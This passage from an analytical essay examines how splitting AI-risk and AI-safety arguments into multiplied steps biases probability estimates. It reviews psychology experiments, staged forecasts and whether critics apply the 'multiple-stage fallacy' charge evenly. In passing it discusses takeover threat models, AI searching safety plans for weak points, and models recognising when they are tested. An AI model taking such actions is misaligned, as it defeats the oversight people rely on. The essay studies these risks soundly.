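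In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using any such number. They argue that we can't infer from the past cases people use for comparison, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This undermines confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of doom. But people still have to make decisions, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that they have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

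In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting two numbers. In the brief's example, a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. At least one side has a star and at least two don't, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. Someone who answers 1/3 has assumed that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones.

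A lower and an upper bound on the risk are often enough for a decision. If the risk is between 5% and 20%, a regulator who will accept at most 1% should refuse permission, and one who will accept 30% can grant it, whatever either assumes about the undecided cases. That assumption matters only to a regulator whose limit is between 5% and 20%.

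## How people's numbers change when a claim is split into steps

People estimate the probabilities behind such bounds, and they often give the same event a different probability when someone describes it in more detail. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1970s, mostly with questions about marbles, cars and causes of death. The errors they found can favor either AI safety arguments or AI risk arguments.

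### Guessing a total from its parts

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose which of two events to bet on. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the events:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
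| Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

In both comparisons, most people chose the worse bet. They preferred betting on seven successful draws in a row to betting on a single draw, and they preferred the single draw to betting on at least one success in seven draws.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, or starting from a number and adjusting it too little. In another of their examples, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. In the bets, the anchor is the chance of success on one draw, 90% or 10%, and people's sense of the overall chance stays too close to it.

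If you swap the colors in the 10% bag, drawing "at least one red" becomes failing at least once to draw red from the 90% bag, which is how the other bet is lost. So people who overestimate the chance of a run of successes also underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. Tversky and Kahneman expected this to make people too optimistic about plans, which need every step to work, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail when any essential part does.

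An informal safety argument is a plan of this kind. A developer who is 95% sure of each of ten steps may feel about 90% sure of the whole plan, but if the steps are independent, the probability is about 60%. People can overestimate a doom story in the same way. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises 60% may feel that the whole story is about 40% likely, though the product is under 5%. Soares could cite the same experiments to explain why people are too hopeful about meeting his fifteen conditions for survival. Multiplying the probabilities corrects this error in both kinds of argument, as long as the inputs are right.

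The marble draws were independent and people knew the odds of each, whereas the steps in an AI argument are one-off events that affect one another. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied both features and concluded that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions. The size of the error with marbles is therefore a poor guide to its size with AI arguments.

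### What people leave out

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three named branches. Students had to divide 100 failures among the causes they saw, and the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

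Anyone who noticed the missing failures should have moved them into "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
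| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 40% of the way to the matching figure and the students only 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject still make this mistake, but less.

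In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. This is the more worrying result for safety cases, because if a developer lists six hazards and forgets six others, reviewers will probably judge the system safer than they should, and adding a line for "other hazards" won't fully fix this. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the electrical cables for separate safety systems ran too close together.

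Short lists can also mislead in the other direction. Cappelen and colleagues originally listed four ways to survive AI, which did not include rival AIs keeping one another in check. A reader who sees only those four will probably give too little weight to other ways we might survive.

The experiment compared people's estimates with other people's, not with repair records, so we can't tell whether the full tree made the students more accurate or made them exaggerate whatever it named.

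### Naming more possibilities

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports that people judge an event more likely when its description names particular ways it could happen, and less likely when someone names particular alternatives to it. For example, "death by drowning, electrocution, a traffic accident or any other accident" usually sounds more likely than "death by accident", though the two mean the same thing.

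People may take the mention of a cause as a hint that it matters. To test this, the researchers asked each person to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit couldn't hint at how common that number of children is, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

Soares's fifteen conditions are also ways to reach ruin, so reading them should make ruin seem more likely. Bentham's Bulldog lists five ways to escape, which should make it seem less likely. Someone who read both lists could be swayed in opposite directions without learning any new facts. This may be one reason long stories of doom sound so improbable when a skeptic tells them stage by stage, since each stage draws attention to another way to escape.

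The three groups of experiments make these predictions:

| | A safety plan that needs every step | A doom story that needs every stage | A list of hazards, any one of them enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound bets | People overrate it | People overrate it | People underrate the total |
| Shortened trees | Looks too good if it omits ways to fail | Looks too likely if it omits ways to escape | Total looks too low if hazards are missing |
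| Naming possibilities | Naming ways to fail lowers confidence | Naming escapes lowers the estimate | Naming more hazards raises the total |

The effect is stronger when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. Asking "in how many of 100 similar cases?" may therefore help with monitoring failures, which happen repeatedly, but it is much less useful for a one-time event like the end of the world.

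### Do staged estimates come out too low?

Yudkowsky complains that people who estimate each stage and multiply will get a total that is too low. These experiments don't test that, because people knew the probability of each draw in the bets, and in the fault trees they divided failures among causes.

The best argument for the complaint is that people usually multiply stages because someone disagrees with them. Each stage that comes true is then evidence that the other person understands the subject better. Suppose you think each of six stages has a 30% chance, a rival thinks each has a 90% chance, and you give the rival a 20% chance of being right. You should then give the first stage a 42% chance. Multiplying 42% by itself for all six stages gives 0.5%. But if the first five stages all happen, the rival is almost certainly right, and you should give the sixth an 89% chance. The correct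 total is about 11%, roughly twenty times higher.

It is hard to judge a later step in an argument as if the earlier steps had proved true, because knowing that a rival has been right five times is different from knowing how the rival thinks. A regulator who doubts a safety case has the same difficulty. If the developer turns out to be right about the first five claims, the regulator should trust the sixth more than at the start.

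The advice to use figures nearer 0% or 100% has its own problem, because people can be overconfident when they give such figures. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1, they were right 90% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds helped only somewhat. If ten independent steps each seem 99% likely but are really 73% likely, the whole argument will seem 90% likely when it is only 4% likely.

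Questions about causes of death easily mislead people because newspapers report murders far more often than strokes, so the 73% figure is probably too pessimistic for engineers who know their own system. Still, safety arguments for dangerous systems need steps that are at least 99% certain, the range where people's stated confidence was least reliable. Risk arguments usually don't need that much certainty in each step.

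Surveys about AI allow a more direct comparison. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* collects the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his premises. The median product of these probabilities was 9.15%. A curve fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that about one in ten such experts would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers rejected his way of dividing the question. Splitting the question into premises evidently didn't lead everyone to a tiny estimate.

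In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow asked 42 people from the AI risk community to estimate the probability of each of six steps, and to give a single probability for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. The steps were much like Carlsmith's but assumed that AGI gets built.

| | Single figure | Product of the average steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
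| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The products are a fifth to a quarter lower than the single figures, which slightly supports Yudkowsky's complaint. But the gap may also have other causes. A single figure can include catastrophes that don't pass through all six steps, so it should be at least as high as the product.

Multiplying averages can also create a gap by itself, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each person's own numbers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. Since the same people answered every question in one sitting, they may also have adjusted some answers to agree with their others. A better test would ask one group about the steps and another group the single question.

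### Being unsure about every step

Froolow was more interested in how much the respondents disagreed. He takes one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The risk is below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the results (the 5,000th root of their product) is 1.6%. Froolow presents this as the best estimate of the risk and concludes that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate it.

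The result is lopsided because the steps' probabilities are multiplied. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one step falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the total falls to 1.3%, because multiplying by 100% leaves the product of the other steps unchanged. One low answer can therefore make the total very small, however high the other answers are.

This part of the essay is right, but the 1.6% is a poor estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the chance of disaster is the ordinary average, about 10%. The geometric mean is 1.4%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose a lot of money. When the draws for each step are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, which is the 18.7% in the table, so being unsure about the steps doesn't lower the risk.

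Mixing different people's answers also ignores how each person's answers are related. A person who thinks alignment is hard may also expect attempts to contain the AI to fail. In the example of the two people at 90% and 10%, mixing their answers lowers the average product from 41% to 25%. And it isn't obvious that disagreement among 42 volunteers measures how uncertain anyone should be.

Froolow's more useful conclusion is that we may well live in a world where the risk is very low, but there is a small chance that it is terrible, so it would be valuable to find out which world we are in. The essay recommends research on questions such as how likely alignment is to be easy. It also says that a 1.6% risk is far from negligible, since most people would think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing them.

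If having many uncertain steps "dissolves" the case for worrying about AI, it can also dissolve a safety argument for deploying it. Suppose a safety argument needs ten independent claims, each 99.9% likely if the evidence is as good as it looks. Suppose also that each claim has a 10% chance of resting on poor evidence that supports only 50%. The chance that at least one claim is weak is then 65%, and a single weak claim lowers the probability of the whole argument to 50% or less. Averaged over all cases, that probability is 59%.

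### A forecast of 0.4%, three years later

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made a staged forecast that events have begun to test. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, including physical work. They required ten things to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones:

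| Step | Probability | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Too low |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | Probably too low |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Possibly too low |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Open |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open |
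| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Open |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | Open |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Open |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Open |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

They knew about the charge of fallacy and admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were general enough to cover other routes, and that they had conditioned on the earlier steps. For example, they raised the chance of war and regulation because governments might panic when AGI appears.

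"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's third error, reluctance to assign probabilities near 0% or 100%. One of the paper's principles is to avoid extreme confidence unless something like a law of physics supports it. Applying that principle to every step led to 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043.

The evidence since then bears mostly on the first two steps. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October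 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Given this, a 60% chance of inventing the algorithms over the next 17 years looks too low.

The second step is less clear. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that AI mastered chess quickly because games take little time and money to play and a computer can tell who won, whereas feedback on driving is slow and expensive. They listed 31 predictions about self-driving cars. Of these, 27 had already proved too optimistic and the other four were not yet due. Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can often check the answer. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI will soon learn trades in which nobody knows for months whether the work was good.

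The cost step lowered the overall probability the most. They reasoned that AGI might need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, and that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so customers evidently find AI worth its price for a lot of work. The cost step requires more than that, because AI would have to do nearly all work for under $25 an hour.

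Changing the steps one after another shows how much depends on each:

| Steps treated as certain | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The first two | 1.7% |
| The first three | 10% |
| The first five | 38% |

Their title is therefore wrong if the software steps are close to certain, but the forecast doesn't become high unless the cost step changes too. The probabilities of the later steps should probably also rise, because if the algorithms arrive in 2028 instead of 2042, the world has many more years to build robots and chip factories. "It happened by 2043" covers both cases, so even a careful forecaster can condition on the wrong one.

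None of this proves that splitting the claim into steps caused the mistake. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning progress in AI well before 2043, and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100. They may turn out to be right that wars and the time needed to build robots and chips will delay it past 2043.

### Errors about capability and errors about risk

Many people who never multiplied any stages also underestimated AI progress. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These were mostly direct forecasts of a single number, so the multiple-stage fallacy can't explain the errors. Todd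 blames his own errors partly on doubting that a recent acceleration would last.

*AI 2027*, a very detailed scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this figure to 75%. Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. Long, detailed scenarios are often wrong, but this one was closer than many cautious forecasts.

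People who underestimated AI's abilities are not necessarily underestimating its dangers, because capability is only one part of a risk argument. All of Froolow's questions assumed that AGI gets built, and respondents still had to judge whether it would be hard to align and whether people could contain it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that superforecasters agreed with AI experts on many predictions about the technology but still disagreed with them about the risk. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so faster progress doesn't make every later step happen faster.

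Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, but AI can also do more of that research. Which effect is larger depends on how hard alignment is, and a mathematics score doesn't measure that.

Some safety arguments are more exposed than others to errors about capability. The cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues scored rests on the model not being capable enough to make attacks much worse. If experts keep underestimating what the next model can do, this kind of argument can fail within months, even if every step was sound when the developer wrote it. Arguments based on the model's goals, or on controls that would hold against a much stronger model, don't depend on capability forecasts in the same way.

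## Whether the charge of fallacy is made selectively

Staged estimates can go wrong in either direction, so an evenhanded critic should find mistakes on both sides of the debate. Critics make two different complaints. One is that an argument needs too many steps, so people should trust it less. The other is the charge of fallacy, that somebody multiplied the stages badly and got a total that is too low. The effect of each depends on its target:

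| Complaint | Against an estimate of catastrophe | Against an estimate of safety |
|---|---|---|
| "It needs too many steps" | Catastrophe looks less likely | Safety looks less likely |
| "You multiplied the stages badly" | Catastrophe looks more likely | Safety looks more likely |

Someone who wanted AI to look dangerous could object that every safety plan depends on too many steps, and call every low estimate of doom fallacious. Someone who wanted AI to look harmless could do the opposite. But each objection is sometimes correct, so making both doesn't prove that a person is being selective.

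### A test for consistency

A critic who applies a rule to one argument should be willing to apply it to:

- an argument for the opposite conclusion
- the critic's own plan or forecast
- any other chain of the same length with equally good evidence

For example, an engineer who raises the score of a safety case that is split into many steps should do the same for an equally careful risk argument.

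A critic can fairly treat two chains differently if the critic states a relevant difference between them. The steps of one chain may depend on one another more, so that if some hold, the rest are likely to hold too. One chain may leave out other routes to the outcome or include steps that the outcome doesn't need. The conclusions may also require different amounts of confidence, as when one would justify precautions and the other deployment. The critic should state the difference when making the charge, because it is easy to invent an excuse later.

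Passing or failing the test doesn't show whether a critic is right about AI. A critic who has written only about AI risk arguments doesn't fail it, because they haven't exempted safety arguments from the charge.

The rule also has to do more than count an argument's pieces. In a section titled "Long-winded arguments tend to fail", one skeptic objected that the argument for AI risk has many necessary pieces. A reader applied the same objection to the weather. "It will rain tomorrow" means that it will rain on this house, the next house, and so on down the street, which sounds very unlikely. "It won't rain tomorrow" has just as many pieces. But having many pieces doesn't make either forecast unlikely, because once it is raining on 99 houses, rain on the hundredth is almost certain.

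### Two dozen problems at once

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue on LessWrong, turns the charge of fallacy against pessimists. Its fictional characters are Doomimir, who expects catastrophe, and Simplicia, who doubts it. Doomimir worries about the "first critical try". People can correct AI's mistakes while it is weaker than they are, but once it is stronger they can't, and a serious mistake is fatal. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change between these periods. Even if researchers foresee three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail, and they will have no solutions for the six changes they didn't foresee.

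Simplicia asks whether this is the same fallacy that Doomimir has mocked elsewhere. If people have a 95% chance of solving each of 24 independent problems, they have a 29% chance of solving them all. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99.6% chance on each, a probability most people would hesitate to give. Simplicia takes this as a clue that the problems aren't independent and that dividing safety into 24 of them is misleading.

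Simplicia's example is image generators, which people managed to build because the problems involved were related. Before they existed, a pessimist could have argued that such a program must learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which compositions and colors people find pleasing, and that nobody could get all of this right at once.

A shared cause can greatly raise the chance that all 24 changes go well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI's good behavior in training carries over well to new situations. If it does, each change has a 99.9% chance of going well. Otherwise, each has a 75% chance. Considered alone, each change still has about a 95% chance of going well, but the chance that all 24 do is 78%, instead of the 29% it would be if the changes were independent.

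A reader replied that nobody got image generation right on the first try. The early programs were crazy, and their developers could keep improving them because nothing terrible happens when a picture is bad. This is a strong reply, because Doomimir thinks failures with powerful AI won't be harmless. If people could try each of the 24 independent problems twice, with a 95% chance of success each time, their chance of solving them all would rise from 29% to 94%. Image generators are therefore good evidence that many problems can share a solution, but weak evidence that people can solve them all in one attempt.

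Another reader of *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* suggested looking at a developer's record. A team that notices one problem after another and fixes each has shown that it can repair failures but tends not to prevent them. A team that has prevented every problem deserves somewhat more trust. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in was a repair, so on this point the evidence favors Doomimir.

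The critical moment might also never come. If monitoring and restrictions improve as fast as AI does, people could keep correcting ever stronger systems. Humanity could then survive without solving all 24 problems on the first try, though the reader who described this possibility thought it as uncertain as alignment itself.

In the dialogue, Doomimir fails the consistency test because he answers only that the question is stupid. The point about harmless failures would have been a better answer. If pessimists are right, people have one chance to make very powerful AI safe, but there are many chances for catastrophe, since a second AI can try to take over after the first one fails. That is a fair reason to treat the two chains differently. Doomimir is also fictional, so his failure doesn't show that any real pessimist is inconsistent.

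### Do longer arguments deserve less trust?

Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak* uses the complaint about length against predictions of doom. Zoellner puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%. The "bad" arguments are long lists of claims with little evidence, such as Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. The "weak" ones are short but prove little, such as the argument that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Zoellner wants arguments that fit into a sentence or two, because each extra detail must also be true. In the comments, Zoellner dismissed one reader's ten-part argument by giving each part a 75% chance of being true and multiplying, which leaves about 6%.

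RobertM, another user of the forum, replied that the length of an argument depends on what its readers already know. A newcomer may need pages of background where an expert needs one sentence, but the argument is equally likely to be true in both cases. Some details only clarify which argument the writer is making, and the conclusion can still be true if those details are wrong. The reader with the ten-part argument similarly said that some of its parts were alternatives.

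RobertM then argued briefly that AI won't have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give it any particular values and most of the people building it don't think they need to find out. A user called TAG objected that this skipped almost the whole argument, including whether AI will be driven by values at all.

TAG's standard is better than Zoellner's because it judges an argument by a list of every premise the conclusion needs and nothing else. If an argument needs three independent premises, each 90% likely, the probability that all of them are true is 73%, even if explaining them takes ten pages. If a one-sentence argument relies on eight such premises without stating them, the probability is 43%.

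Zoellner is fairly even-handed about the opposite conclusion. The rule would also dismiss long arguments for survival, and Zoellner's optimism doesn't depend on one. Zoellner openly defers to expert surveys and a prediction market instead. The market gave 13%, and Zoellner calculates that one "bit" of evidence from the weak arguments would raise this to at most 30%. One bit doubles the odds, so the correct figure is 23%.

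Seth Herd, another commenter, agreed that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad but called those for survival "equally incomplete and bad". He compared the debate to asking whether people would survive driving a speedboat at 90 miles an hour before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine. If he is right, most of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes by default.

Two of Zoellner's own claims do worse on the test. Zoellner gives doom less than a 1% chance if AGI arrives after 2040, assuming that another decade with near-human AI would be enough to learn to control it. Avoiding doom this way probably requires researchers to find methods that work on stronger AI, developers to use them, and the methods to keep working. For 99% confidence overall, each of these three steps would have to be about 99.7% likely.

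The other is Zoellner's example of a good short argument, that regulation makes nuclear power expensive by requiring it to be "as safe as possible". Zoellner immediately mentions questions the argument depends on, such as how much of the cost comes from regulation and whether other countries build plants more cheaply. The argument has unstated steps, as RobertM's does.

### Pessimists on safety plans

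Some people who object to reasoning in stages about doom reason that way about safety. Harms charged Bentham's Bulldog with the fallacy, then argued in five steps, each given a probability of 80%, that a frightening incident was unlikely to lead to a lasting ban. He also writes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that an alignment plan needs "all the parts" to hold.

The five steps fairly show that the blogger's 60% fits badly with his own arithmetic. They are a weaker reason to think that 60% is too high, because success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely. People frightened enough to band together and win would probably also keep the ban. If the first two steps are 80% likely and the other three are 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 47%, compared with 33% if every step is 80% likely.

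Harms states a relevant difference for alignment plans by comparing alignment to cybersecurity, where an adversary looks for the weak part. Suppose a plan has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound. A problem that hits one part at random has a 90% chance of hitting a sound one. An adversary who can try every part fails only if all ten are sound, which is 35% likely. This justifies treating the plan as a long chain if AI does search for weaknesses and there is no backup when one part fails.

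Harms also says MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. For that to work, most of the same five steps have to happen, and then the research has to succeed. His position is consistent because he doesn't treat a ban as likely. A plan with a 20% chance of success can be well worth trying even if it gives little reason to feel safe. Soares defends his fifteen conditions differently, declining to multiply their probabilities because he says the conditions are linked.

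Yudkowsky has made the charge against Carlsmith, who also worries about AI risk. In a LessWrong exchange, he attributed Carlsmith's 5% estimate to the multiple-stage fallacy and described the second premise as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. A reader who agreed with the charge pointed out that the premise was about strong incentives to build a more specific kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The reader also gave a better reason for the charge, arguing that AI could easily take over even without those incentives. If so, Carlsmith's list includes a step that isn't necessary for catastrophe.

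### An optimist's own plan

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei objects that the usual argument for inevitable doom "masks many hidden assumptions". One is that AI models single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, which he says doesn't match what Anthropic's researchers have found.

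He then proposes four defenses against AI that acts on its own harmful goals:

- training models to have good character and values
- looking inside models to understand what they are doing
- monitoring models in use and publishing the problems
- coordinating across the industry and society, including through laws that bind every developer

If people act decisively and carefully, he thinks, "our odds are good".

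His plan is partly a set of layers and partly a chain. The first two defenses can back each other up, and he wants reliability "in several different, independent ways". But he also warns that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, so the plan needs the careful companies to succeed and something to restrain the careless ones.

Harmful goals are also only one of five dangers on Amodei's list. The others are misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. If humanity had an independent 90% chance of handling each, it would have a 59% chance of handling all five. That understates the chance of survival, since economic disruption can be severe without being an existential catastrophe. Counting only harmful goals and the two kinds of misuse gives 73%. Amodei gives no probabilities,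 so readers can't tell what he means by good odds or whether he has allowed for how the risks combine.

Still, he treats the two sides more evenly than this suggests. He rejects the argument from first principles that doom is inevitable, or even probable, but accepts a weaker argument that AI could go wrong in many strange ways. For instance, a model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He also thinks training probably contains a vast number of traps, some of which people may notice only when it is too late, which is close to Doomimir's argument. He admits that alignment techniques across the industry may fail together, and that models can recognize when someone is testing them.

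Some critics accused him of attacking a straw man. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, called that accusation false. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect catastrophe with near certainty, so he is criticizing a view that people actually hold, although their case doesn't have to depend on models pursuing a single narrow goal.

Amodei is less evenhanded about slowing AI down. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. A reader replied that predicting whether countries can cooperate seems about as hard as predicting whether alignment will work. There is more historical evidence about rival governments than about powerful AI. But Amodei's case against a slowdown is still a fairly clean story about how governments will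 behave, and he distrusts clean theoretical stories when they are about AI.

### People who discount their own side

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) applies the complaint about length to a plan that it considers the best from any leading AI company, the one Google published in April 2025. It counts eight conditions:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
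2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
3. Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or people can easily spot misalignment, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
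8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

The essay gives no probabilities. If each condition were 90% likely given the earlier ones, all eight would hold with 43% probability. That is a reasonable challenge to the plan, but the essay's claim that the whole plan fails if any condition does is probably too strong. The essay acknowledges that Google has a second line of defense, meant to limit the harm from a misaligned model, so some of the conditions may be helpful rather than necessary.

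The essay recommends having several plans that depend on different conditions, so that one can work when the others fail. A reader doubted that this would avoid the long chain, because people would still need a series of AIs in which each reliably aligns its successor. If each of twenty such handovers had a 99% chance of success, all twenty would succeed 82% of the time, and every plan that relied on them would have at most that chance of success.

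*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also describes building an off switch and halting dangerous AI development as the strategy that depends on the fewest conditions. Harms counted five steps from a warning to a ban, and Amodei thinks even a substantial slowdown is unworkable. All three take the danger seriously but disagree about how demanding a halt would be. The number of conditions is therefore weak evidence until somebody defends the list and estimates how likely each condition is.

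Carlsmith is the clearest example of someone who discounts both kinds of argument. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and in *Giving AIs safe motivations* he breaks the task of making AI safe into four steps. He warns that three of them pose deep challenges and will require significant scientific progress. He hopes that AI will speed up this research, but he doesn't present the approach as a detailed plan that he is highly confident will work.

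### What the cases can show

The cases come out like this under the test:

| Case | Charge | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* | Doomimir makes safety look hopeless by listing two dozen problems | Image generators could fail harmlessly, but powerful AI may not | Doomimir fails, but the reply gives a fair reason for treating the chains differently |
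| Zoellner on doom | Long arguments need too many things to be true | Length often reflects missing background | Fairly even about doom and survival, uneven about Zoellner's own claims |
| Harms on Bentham's Bulldog | Stages make doom look unlikely | Harms uses stages to make a ban look unlikely | Partly selective, but fair about adversaries |
| Yudkowsky on Carlsmith | The 5% comes from the fallacy | Yudkowsky misdescribed a premise | Unclear, because the exchange doesn't compare a similar safety argument |
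| Amodei on doom | The argument hides many assumptions | His own plan has many parts and no probabilities | Fairly even about risk, uneven about a slowdown |
| *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* on Google | The plan needs eight conditions | Some may not be necessary | Applies the rule to its own side, a little harshly |
| Carlsmith on his own approach | Three of the four steps are very hard | AI may help with the research | Consistent |

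Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often critics make these charges against each side. A useful count would need multi-step arguments of similar quality for both conclusions, and judges would have to assess them without knowing which conclusion each supported. The count would also have to compare rates rather than totals. If critics objected to 40 of 200 risk arguments and 10 of 50 safety arguments, risk arguments would attract four times as many objections, but the rate would be 20% for both.

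Seven cases can't replace such a count, especially since one involves fictional characters and most come from the same few online communities. Disputes about the fallacy are also much easier to find than arguments that somebody treated fairly. The cases show that both people worried about AI and people hopeful about it sometimes apply a rule unevenly, but not which group does it more.

They show even less about motive. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely has good reason to suspect a mistake in an argument for 2.6%, and will examine it more closely than an argument for 85%. That can be reasonable, as long as the person counts the same things as mistakes in both. People also write about the arguments they are answering, as Harms did when he replied to a book review. Some critics conceded errors, including Harms over "RLHF" and Yudkowsky over Carlsmith's premise. This is slight evidence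 of good faith, though neither concession required a change of conclusion.
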